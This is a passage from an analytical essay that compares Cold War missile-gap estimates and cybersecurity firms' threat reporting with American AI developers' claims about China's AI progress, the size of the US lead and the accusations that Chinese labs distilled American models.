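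The Air Force also resisted scrutiny. It kept a long list of suspected launch sites to itself until a committee under one of its own colonels demanded to see it. A working group then examined about 95 locations and could confirm only the already known test range. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which operated the American nuclear bombers, argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, a claim that photographs probably could not have disproved.

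Other facts fit the explanation less well. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* (1986), Stoertz recalled that the agencies were "pretty much all on board" in the first estimates after Sputnik. The Army and Navy apparently did not object to a forecast that helped the Air Force. In NIE 11-8-59, the State Department's intelligence office, which had no missiles to buy, leaned towards the high end for mid-1961. The Army and Navy leaned towards 140, which was still 35 times the real number.

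For mid-1961, the Air Force was 181 launchers too high and the Army and Navy were 136 too high, so three quarters of the Air Force's error was shared by services that would have preferred the opposite answer. In the August 1960 forecasts for mid-1963, the Air Force overshot by about 600 and the CIA by about 300, so roughly half of the Air Force's error was its own. Interests, or the convictions that went with them, seem to have mattered more the further ahead the analysts had to look.

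Stoertz knew some of the Air Force officers and told his interviewer that most of them believed their own analysis. An officer from Strategic Air Command thought it obvious that a great power should build a large intercontinental force, and expected Soviet planners to agree. Stoertz thought such officers held on to their original estimate too long.

In his 1968 review for the CIA, Stoertz put most of the blame on missing evidence. American intelligence could not search most of the Soviet Union, so analysts refused to treat the absence of known bases as proof that there were none. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed some. This defence is reasonable, though Stoertz had worked on the estimates himself and the CIA was reviewing its own mistake. Missing evidence explains why the analysts were uncertain, but not why they all erred in the same direction. The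 more likely cause of that is their shared assumption that the Soviets wanted to threaten American bomber bases and would build the missiles to do so as soon as they could.

British analysts saw much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but made more accurate estimates of Soviet ICBMs. Different starting assumptions in London and Washington probably explain more of this contrast than budgets do. Britain was not building ICBMs, which could support the self-interest explanation, but for most of the period the same analysts did poorly on the medium-range and intermediate-range missiles that threatened Britain.

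O'Daly (2016), in *Living in the Shadow*, a doctoral thesis on British intelligence, found that British analysts did not inflate their estimates of Soviet bombers. But when the British government cancelled its ballistic missile, Blue Streak, it relied on intelligence that later proved inaccurate. A major objection to Blue Streak was that Soviet missiles could destroy it in its fixed launch sites. Fear of Soviet missiles was therefore a reason not to buy Blue Streak, whereas in the United States it helped the Air Force argue for more weapons.

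Discounting advice because of who gives it can also be a mistake. Kaplan writes in Bird and Bird that few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took the Army and Navy's low figures seriously in 1960. Both services plainly wanted the Air Force to get less money. The head of naval intelligence also had a record of underrating Soviet science, and for years refused to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. These were decent reasons for suspicion, but the low figures were the closest to the truth.

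### A contractor's complaint

Thomas Lanphier's dealings with the CIA are the closest parallel to an AI developer briefing officials about China. Lanphier was an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas, an American ICBM. In August 1958 he and Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, told CIA director Allen Dulles that the agency's staff were misleading him about how many ICBMs the Soviets had tested. Dulles had the claim investigated, but the investigators found nothing to support it and stood by the CIA's count of six. They suspected that Lanphier's sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles.

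Lanphier was wrong about the tests but knew something useful. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 test flights before it was ready for service. If the Soviets had flown only six, they could hardly have 100 missiles ready in 1959 or 1960, as the agencies were predicting. Lanphier inferred that the CIA had missed some tests. Over the following months, the CIA came to believe instead that its prediction was wrong.

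Other contractors similarly helped the CIA by explaining what it took to deploy American missiles. Using that information, a CIA analyst worked out that a Soviet force of about 500 missiles might require as many as 500,000 construction workers. Activity on that scale should have left noticeable signs. The companies were useful because they knew about missiles, but they were a poor source on the Soviet Union, much as AI developers know more about AI than about China.

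Stoertz accepted that people in Lanphier's position had a vested interest, but thought they meant what they said. They felt short of money, assumed Soviet designers had as much as they wanted, and concluded that the Soviets must be far ahead.

### What recorded dissent could and could not do

In NIE 11-8-59, the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented with his own figure for each year and explained which assumption produced it, so readers could see how far the Air Force disagreed and why. An averaged estimate would have hidden the disagreement, and historians could not have judged each agency's accuracy separately. The agencies continued to record dissents, including in the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons.

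But recorded dissent has limits. It didn't help in 1957, because every agency accepted the same mistake. By August 1960 it was arguably excessive, with 36 dissenting footnotes in one estimate. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, two CIA analysts whose history Bird and Bird reprint, thought that this estimate had increased uncertainty when it should have reduced it.

Dissents also can't help people who never see them. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the estimates to contractors, including RAND, whose strategists then got their figures from the Air Force. The strategists tested their conclusions by imagining a Soviet attack with only 150 or 250 missiles and thought they were being more than reasonable, not knowing that some agencies expected only 50. Symington and most other Democratic senators also heard mainly the Air Force's side.

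When the Eisenhower administration announced lower figures in January 1960, senators suspected politicization, the shaping of intelligence judgements to suit what policymakers want to hear. The lower figures supported the administration's claim that its existing missile programme was adequate. Stoertz recalled Symington charging that officials had falsified the intelligence to balance the budget. Stoertz insisted that the analysts had never considered American budgets. The senators had good reason to be suspicious, but even the lower figures turned out to be much too high.

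The Eisenhower administration had helped to cause its own trouble over the missile gap. A year earlier, its defence secretary had told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. John F. Kennedy had criticized Eisenhower's defence policy as a senator. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* describes a recording in which Kennedy, by then president, suggested that the idea of a gap had come partly from the Eisenhower administration.

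### Underestimates in the 1960s and Team B

During the 1960s American analysts made the opposite error. Satellites let them count the launchers the Soviets had already built, but forecasts still depended on guesses about Soviet aims. Many officials assumed that Moscow would settle for fewer missiles than the United States had. Instead, the Soviet ICBM force overtook the American one around 1970, and by the middle of the decade it had about 1,600 launchers to the Americans' 1,054. Stoertz admitted to "a fair number of substantial underestimates" in the years after the missile gap. The Air Force had correctly predicted that the Soviets would build a very large force, but had expected it several years too early.

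In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist whose work at RAND in the 1950s had warned of a Soviet surprise attack, compared past American forecasts with what the Soviets later built. Even the high end of the forecasts had usually been too low. Critics of the CIA took this as evidence of a lasting bias, and a board of outside advisers to the president pressed for an independent review. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, agreed to let outsiders examine the same intelligence as the agencies and write competing assessments. There were three panels, but the name "Team B" usually refers to the one on Soviet strategic objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. The organizers deliberately chose members who already took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the agencies did.

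Team B was right to accuse the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that an adversary thinks as they do, which was an important weakness in the earlier estimates. American officials regarded nuclear weapons mainly as a deterrent and had been too ready to believe that Soviet leaders would stop building once they had enough to deter. The panel was also right that the Soviet military planned seriously for fighting a nuclear war, though this did not prove that the political leadership expected to win one.

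Team B's specific forecasts were worse. The panel expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that many. It also underestimated the economic limits on Soviet military growth. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had barely risen since about 1976, the year Team B wrote its report.

Team B's argument about submarines repeated the worst reasoning of the missile gap. The panel found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a new way to detect American submarines without relying on sound. It suggested that they might already have done so unseen, given how much effort they had put into the problem. Analysts in 1960 had more excuse for such reasoning because they could not photograph most of the Soviet Union.

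Money probably had little to do with these errors. The organizers had picked people for their opinions, and those people reached predictable conclusions. Bush did not also appoint a panel of outsiders who thought the estimates were too high. The agencies were already becoming more pessimistic by 1976, so they may have needed that panel more than the one he appointed.

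## Do companies that sell security exaggerate threats?

Some companies that sell weapons or computer security do exaggerate threats. Researchers have better evidence that sellers publicize the threats their customers will pay to avoid and neglect the others, which is a less obvious fault.

### Defence contractors

Contractors rarely write official threat assessments, but they can influence the people who do. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists several people with ties to both government and industry. Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, came from Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Christian Brose moved from staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee to chief strategy officer at Anduril. Theo Wold of Palantir, a data analysis company with large military contracts, joined the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board in 2026. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive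 of Google, chaired a national commission on AI and pushed for more spending on military AI while his own firm invested in AI start-ups.

It is much harder to show that such people changed what the government believed. In October 2024 Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, wrote that the country was in a "state of undeclared emergency" and that the threat from China required the Pentagon to buy technology faster and with fewer rules. Within months the Trump administration was doing much of what he wanted. But Donald Rumsfeld had complained about the Pentagon's purchasing rules as defence secretary in 2001, and by 2015 senior officials were asking Silicon Valley for help in staying ahead of China and Russia. Sankar was partly repeating worries that officials already had.

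Researchers have looked more closely at think tanks. Freeman (2023), in *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, found a clear correlation between arms industry funding and the policies that think tanks recommended on Ukraine. He also reported in Responsible Statecraft (2023) that 78 per cent of the top-ranked American foreign policy think tanks had defence funding. Freeman works for the Quincy Institute, itself a think tank that advocates a less military foreign policy. He did not try to establish that the money caused the recommendations, and contractors may give to people who already agree with them. Outsiders also struggle to trace the money, and Freeman and Cleveland-Stout (2025) rated only nine of the top 50 American think tanks as fully transparent about their funding.

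Egeland and Pelopidas came closer to observing an effect in *No such thing as a free donation*, a study of research on nuclear weapons policy. They surveyed 45 leading think tanks around the world, and all of them had taken money from companies that make nuclear weapons systems or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. These governments funded 91 per cent of the think tanks, and the companies funded 58 per cent.

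The two researchers also interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who managed grants for funders. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. One said that a director had cancelled a research project under pressure from its main funder. Another recalled colleagues suggesting it was better to write about terrorists than about government militarism. A manager at a weapons contractor said the company hoped its grants would make recipients hesitate before contradicting its interests.

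Thirteen interviews can show that these things happen, but not how often. Egeland and Pelopidas concluded that direct censorship was fairly rare and that funders had most influence through their choice of whom to support. An analyst may sincerely believe an alarming report and still have the job because a contractor liked its message. Neither Freeman nor Egeland and Pelopidas compared a think tank's threat assessments before and after a donor began funding it, so their work doesn't show whether the money raised the estimates, or by how much.

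### Were cyber threats inflated?

Cybersecurity firms are a closer precedent for AI developers, because they observe attacks, report them to governments and sell the defence. *Loving the Cyber Bomb* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) argued that Washington was exaggerating the danger of attacks on computer networks. Brito wrote in a summary, *Threat inflation in cybersecurity policy* (Technology Liberation Front, 2011), that there was very little verifiable evidence of the danger, and warned that a "cyber-industrial complex" might be creating demand for security as well as supplying it. Brito and Watkins compared the alarm with the case for invading Iraq and, in the 2012 journal version of their paper, with the bomber gap of the 1950s.

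Brito and Watkins's own examples suggest that companies were not the only source of the alarm. Their working paper opens with Carl Levin, then chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, telling a hearing that cyberattacks could be devastating. At the time, Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either* welcomed the debate but said that Brito and Watkins had reached the wrong conclusions.

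Later attacks made their scepticism seem less justified. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In 2017 NotPetya, Russian malware aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House estimated at about $10 billion. In 2021 a criminal gang's attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut the largest fuel pipeline on the US East Coast for several days.

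These attacks do not by themselves show that the earlier warnings were well founded. In 2011 there was already one strong piece of evidence for the warnings, because the computer worm Stuxnet had physically damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme. There was much less evidence that a few hackers could do as much harm to a country as an army could. Brito and Watkins had a good case against that claim, but anyone who took them to mean that cyberattacks would remain a minor problem was badly misled.

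Security firms supplied some of the best evidence against the more extreme warnings. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2013 that an operation like Stuxnet was beyond a lone hacker, a small group of amateurs or even organized criminals, and he relied mainly on the firms' reports about it.

### What security firms leave out

Lindsay later studied such reports with Maschmeyer and Deibert. Their paper, *A tale of two cybers*, collected 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security firms and 71 from independent research centres. For each one, they recorded where the victims were, which state (if any) the report blamed, and how much attention it gave to civil society, which includes activists, journalists and charities.

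Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports, or 13 per cent, discussed an attack on civil society. Such attacks were the main subject of 22 reports and a secondary subject of 30, and the other 30 mentioned them only in passing. Just eight commercial reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets. Governments buy this software from companies to break into phones and computers. By 2018, the Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, had detected spyware infrastructure in 51 countries.

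The firms and the independent centres also blamed different states for attacks on civil society.

| State blamed | Campaigns in commercial reports | Campaigns in independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| China, Russia or Iran | 35 | 6 |
| Any other state | 5 | 11 |

The other states in the independent reports included Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all US partners. None of the three appeared in the commercial reports as an attacker of civil society.

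A security firm can give a biased picture of threats even if every account it publishes is accurate, so checking the accounts for errors won't reveal the bias. Suppose hackers carry out 1,000 attacks, half on companies and half on activists, and the firm publishes accurate accounts of 50 attacks on companies and 5 on activists. A reader who takes these 55 accounts as typical will think that activists suffer about 9 per cent of attacks, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

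The authors think firms select attacks this way because public reports are mainly advertisements. Customers can't easily measure how good a security firm is, so firms try to impress them by analyzing dramatic attacks. One researcher at a prominent firm told them that an attack needed something unique to get into a public report. Inexpensive attacks on people who can't afford the product make poor advertising. When the Citizen Lab described a campaign against Tibetan activists that had cost the hackers roughly $1,000, no firm followed up. Six months later, a firm did report on the same hackers, who had become more sophisticated.

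Some security firms had evidence that hackers were targeting civil society, which commercial reports often left out. SecureWorks found that 36 per cent of the targets in one campaign by APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, belonged to civil society. Only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society. In 2018 Trend Micro reported that another group, Tropic Trooper, focused on government, healthcare, transport and high-tech industry. The report's list of technical clues included a web domain with "tibetnews" in its name, but the report did not discuss the domain.

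Maschmeyer and colleagues could not say how far firms under-report attacks on civil society, because nobody knows how many such attacks occur. Reports from independent centres don't show the true share either, because those centres go looking for these attacks. The researchers acknowledged this, and also that counting reports does not prove why firms chose them. Part of the reason may be that firms mostly see attacks on the networks they protect, and few charities can pay for protection. That would still bias the record, even if no firm had decided to hide anything.

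The authors also had interests, although they declared no conflict. One of them, Ronald Deibert, directs the Citizen Lab, and their article calls for more independent research and for charitable foundations to do more about these threats. Their data are public, so others can check the counts.

They also argue that skewed reporting helped leave officials and scholars unprepared for Russia's interference in the 2016 US election, which relied on stolen emails and disinformation. This is plausible but hard to prove. The firm FireEye had already said in 2014, in the first commercial report on APT28, that the group's targeting of journalists could help it spread disinformation. Officials could have read that warning, but the many later reports about governments and armies may have made it easy to forget.

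### The ransomware paper

A much cruder distortion appeared in April 2025, when *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) claimed that AI drove 80 per cent of ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. Two of the paper's four authors were affiliated with MIT Sloan, a business school, and the other two worked for Safe Security, which sells tools for managing cyber risk. The paper recommended using AI to measure such risk and cited a page on Safe Security's website.

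The paper labelled certain gangs "AI-enabled" and counted all of their attacks, rather than finding signs of AI in individual attacks. This produced the figure of 80.83 per cent, or 2,272 of 2,811 attacks. Some of the labels rested on little evidence. For Akira, a gang with 314 attacks in 2024, the paper cited a web page whose title described the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025".

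The total is doubtful too. The paper gives 2,811 as the number of recorded ransomware incidents, but that is exactly the number of 2024 attacks by the ten gangs in another of its tables. Eight of those ten gangs carried out the 2,272 attacks. The famous percentage therefore seems to be the eight gangs' share of attacks by the ten, with all other ransomware gangs left out.

The claim circulated for months. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on a security news site, that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Then Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the gangs, called the paper's findings "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He said the paper contained no evidence that the gangs used AI, and that one of its examples, Emotet, had not existed for years. MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a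 note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews".

Michael Siegel, the lead author, replied that the main points were that criminals were using AI more, that someone should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare. The first point may well be right, but the paper's summary had stated the 80 per cent figure without qualification. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, Beaumont thought the paper resembled marketing. That is a fair suspicion given Safe Security's role, but MIT researchers also published the figure under their own names, and people probably believed it more because of MIT's name than the company's.

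### When does reputation keep sellers honest?

Security firms can reply that customers would leave a firm that was often wrong, and that they hold data nobody else has. The claim about data is largely true. Most of the public evidence about Stuxnet came from their reports, and independent centres have far less money to gather such evidence. In response to criticism that firms neglect civil society, the security executive Lenny Zeltser told Cybersecurity Dive that taxpayer-funded organizations should fill the gap if society found the firms' coverage insufficient. A firm has no obvious duty to investigate attacks on people it does not serve, but if it doesn't, governments need to know that its reports do not cover a representative sample of attacks.

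The argument from reputation is strongest for specific technical claims. When a firm describes a piece of malware, its competitors can often examine the same code, and they have a reason to look for mistakes. In August 2025 the security company ESET thought it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware in criminal use. It turned out to be a prototype by university researchers, as Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* recounts. The researchers could recognize their work because ESET had pointed to a particular program.

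Broad claims are harder to correct. Beaumont could challenge the ransomware paper because he tracked the same gangs, but the press had already spread the number. Omissions are even harder to correct, because customers rarely notice when a firm doesn't publish a report, and the activists who might notice don't buy from the firm.

Missing an attack also hurts a security firm's reputation more than raising a false alarm. A firm that fails to warn of an attack may lose the victim's business. If it warns of an attack that never comes, it can say that its product kept the attackers out, and the customer usually can't tell whether that is true. Firms probably have more reason to be careful in the private reports that subscribers pay for and act on than in the free ones that advertise their services.

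AI developers risk less from a bad forecast than security firms do. Developers' customers pay mainly for models, so developers would probably lose few sales over a mistaken estimate of China's progress. Their American competitors could point out the mistake, but those companies also benefit when US officials worry about China.

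## How have developers' claims about China held up?

American AI developers have generally not exaggerated how good Chinese models are. Anthropic's best-known estimate, for example, puts China further behind than several independent tests do. Developers have had weaker evidence for their claims about what the Chinese government wants, and much of their explanation of how Chinese companies kept up depends on records that only the developers can see.

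### An "AGI Manhattan Project"

In 2017 Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs it, warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". To keep up with it, he said, his own company would need billions in public funding. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported these statements in The New Yorker in spring 2026. According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, Altman made the claim about China repeatedly, and when officials asked for his source he answered, "I've heard things."

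One official who looked into the claim concluded, "It was just being used as a sales pitch." Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. The AI policy publication Transformer retells the story in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* without a reply from Altman.

The official's quotation leaves open the possibility that Altman had heard a rumour and believed it, though Futurism took it to mean that he had made it all up. Either way, he based a request for billions on a source he would not name. China's cabinet did publish a plan that year to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, but that is very different from a secret crash programme. Transformer also points out that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which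 a state project on that scale would need.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, as chairman. Its 15 members included Oracle's chief executive Safra Catz, Amazon's cloud chief Andy Jassy and senior figures from Microsoft and Google. In 2021 the commission warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared, and that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI suppliers, more federal research money and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

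The members' employers stood to gain from much of this. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud computing work worth up to $9 billion, which shows how much military computing was worth to the companies whose executives were advising on it. The Pentagon had been trying to buy such services since before the commission reported, so the award doesn't show that the report won them the business.

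The commission was right to worry about China's progress. According to the German broadcaster DW, China has gone from up to five years behind in top-tier AI to a few months behind. But the evidence about Chinese models doesn't show whether the Pentagon needed to spend five times as much.

### OpenAI's submission to the White House

In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party meant to overtake America in AI by 2030. It also made the political argument that whoever leads in AI will shape how the world uses it, so AI "built on democratic principles" must prevail over the authoritarian kind. It said the government could help by speeding up data-centre construction, using more AI itself and letting developers train models on copyrighted works. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, with at least one in every policy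 proposal.

The 2030 date was reasonably based on the Chinese government's own plan. OpenAI was less persuasive when it used that goal to justify every item on its list. Newspapers and authors were already suing the company for training on their work, so it would have wanted looser copyright rules even if China had no AI industry.

Meta's history shows how the way a company talks about China can change with its business interests. Mark Zuckerberg went jogging in Tiananmen Square in 2016, in what Transformer calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. In 2018, when senators were considering new rules after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he told them that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. He may have been right about facial recognition, but he gave the warning when his company needed an argument against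 regulation.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible outcomes of the competition. Anthropic expects developers to have built AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028. Whoever leads will set the rules for it, and the company wants democracies to do so. The Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for censorship, repression and hacking. The need for human enforcers has always limited how far authoritarian governments can go, and powerful AI could remove that limit. Anthropic also thinks a close race would be dangerous in itself, because companies would release models faster and with less care.

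According to the paper, the outcome depends mainly on chips, because Chinese developers have talent, energy and data but too little computing power. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. It argues that Chinese companies stay close by smuggling American chips or using them in foreign data centres, and by training on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation. Anthropic says the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington stopped both the access to chips and the distillation, and that China could otherwise be almost level by 2028.

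Anthropic would benefit from nearly everything it recommends, including promoting American AI abroad, which would help it find customers. But Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, was one of the people who did the key work on the Biden administration's chip controls, according to a WIRED report that Transformer cites. He evidently supported the controls before Anthropic hired him, and that may be part of why the company wanted him.

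Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in ChinAI with *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. His strongest objection is to Anthropic's claim that a government could field a new military capability in "weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would put AI to use faster than America if its models caught up, since Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, export controls look less attractive, because China would have time to build its own chip industry.

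Ding's historical evidence applies better to armies than to hacking, because a hacker can use a new model the day it comes out, without reorganizing anything. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, used a Chinese model to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Ding himself saw "some validity" in Anthropic's fear that Beijing would have had first access to a Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, because Chinese rules may require companies to report software flaws to the government.

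Ding also unfairly accuses Anthropic of moving its forecast from 2026 to 2028, and compares this to preachers who keep announcing the end of the world. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The 2026 paper describes a world in 2028 in which such systems "have arrived", which is consistent with the earlier forecast.

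Other specialists question whether China is in the same race. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. The government's main AI plan, called AI+, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI. The latest five-year plan, from March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths" towards AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but Chinese developers have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

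American developers, who are trying to build AGI, may therefore be assuming that Beijing wants it for the same reasons. Team B found this mistake, called mirror-imaging, in American estimates of the Soviet Union. It would weaken Anthropic's account of a contest for lasting supremacy more than the rest of the argument, because a government can use a nearly frontier model for surveillance and hacking without caring about AGI.

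The critics have fewer obvious interests in the outcome than the companies do. Transformer's main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic, which should, if anything, have made Transformer's article gentler. Ding was surprised that Anthropic's paper had provoked so little debate, and noted that many of the people best qualified to criticize it now work for Anthropic or hope to.

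China's government is a less neutral critic. In September 2026 Amodei proposed measures that he thought would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years. China's foreign ministry called his warning "fearmongering", according to the Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, attributes the proposals to commercial motives in its title. Chinese AI executives have given Anthropic's case more support. Several have complained that a shortage of chips is holding them back, and they have no reason to help an American competitor.

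### How large is the American lead?

On 15 July 2026 Chhabra told the Aspen Security Forum that America was six to nine months ahead, calling this "kind of an average if you look at models" (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Two months earlier, Anthropic's paper had said only "at least several months". David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already used the six-to-nine-month figure in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Sacks is on the opposite side of the export control debate from Chhabra, as he would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than encourage China to make its own.

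Independent researchers usually calculate the gap by taking a model's score on a set of tests and finding when the leading models first did as well. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 contrasts this with asking how long catching up with today's frontier will take, which requires a forecast. Using the first method, Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight (downloadable) model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

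Most such studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, but their results are still useful here because the leading open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese. The British figure in the table comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. The May figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The October figure also appears in Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

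| Date in 2026 | Source | What was compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| 15 July | Chhabra, for Anthropic | "Kind of an average" across models | 6 to 9 months |
| 17 July | UK AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| About the end of July | Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| 16 October | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
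| 3 December | Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

On general ability, the independent figures closest in date to Chhabra's remark are three and four months, about half of his. On hacking, the British figure overlaps with the lower part of his range. Epoch AI's October figure is within his range, but it describes a later model, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Anthropic's number therefore does not overstate the Chinese threat and, if wrong, probably understates it.

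Some evidence supports a larger figure. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests may understate the gap. The British testers found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short hacking exercises and almost seven months behind in a more realistic test, a simulated attack on a company network. They considered the second result weaker evidence because it came from fewer tests. The US government's testers at CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

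Outsiders cannot compare models that companies have not released. American developers may have reached a given score months before the public saw it, which would make their true lead longer. Anthropic believes Chinese companies have also begun to withhold their best models. If so, studies of open-weight models miss some of China's progress.

Anthropic's interests don't clearly predict its estimate of six to nine months. A company that wanted to frighten Congress could have quoted Epoch AI's estimate of four months, though Anthropic's is also short enough to cause alarm. Intelligence agencies, which have no models to sell, also seem to have misjudged China. Officials told Axios in June that Chinese and Japanese models had caught up faster than the agencies expected (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

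### The distillation accusations

Chhabra also told the Aspen forum that America could have been "a year to 18 months ahead" if Chinese companies had not distilled American models. By his figures, distillation had cut the lead in half. This claim matters more for policy than claims about the size of the lead, and outsiders have much less evidence to check it against.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, details of the requests and other technical clues, but it published only totals and descriptions, not the underlying records. The accused companies know whether the accusation is true, but they have a strong incentive to deny it. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity that month, which provides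 some corroboration, although both companies also have models to protect.

Anthropic's May paper added evidence from China. An article in a state-owned outlet had called distillation the "back door" that Chinese developers depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher had described it as a shortcut. Together with the American reports, this evidence makes it hard to doubt that Chinese companies distil American models, but it doesn't show how much they gain. Anthropic can count the exchanges but can't observe what a competitor did with them. The most direct test would be to retrain a Chinese model without the distilled material and compare the two versions, which only its developer could do.

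The accusation had grown by July, when Chhabra said that "virtually all" of China's leading laboratories were distilling American models, and that Anthropic was closing "on the order of millions of accounts per week" that helped them. This number is hard to compare with the 24,000 accounts in February, because distillation may have increased enormously or Anthropic may have started counting accounts with a looser connection to it. An independent auditor could find out by examining a sample of the closed accounts.

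The accusation suits Anthropic because it presents Chinese success as borrowed from products like Claude and supports a law against a practice that helps competitors undercut Anthropic's prices. The paper calls distillation "illicit" but also asks Congress for a "legislative clarification" that distillation attacks are illegal, so the law was evidently not settled. By May the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill on the subject. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* said the timing of Anthropic's paper was no coincidence.

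Ding wondered whether Anthropic was the right company to complain, given that it had paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it pirated half a million books. That is a fair comment on Anthropic's standing, but it doesn't affect whether the accusation is true. He also cited the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks Anthropic's definition of the practice is so broad that rules based on it could hurt American developers.

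### Nvidia and chip smuggling

Nvidia, which loses chip sales when Washington restricts exports, has called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A trade group that lobbies for AI developers, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, also resisted stronger controls.

Nvidia had an interest in low estimates of chip smuggling, and for a long time it gave them. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and packed chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales". In May, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips and pointed out that Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons.

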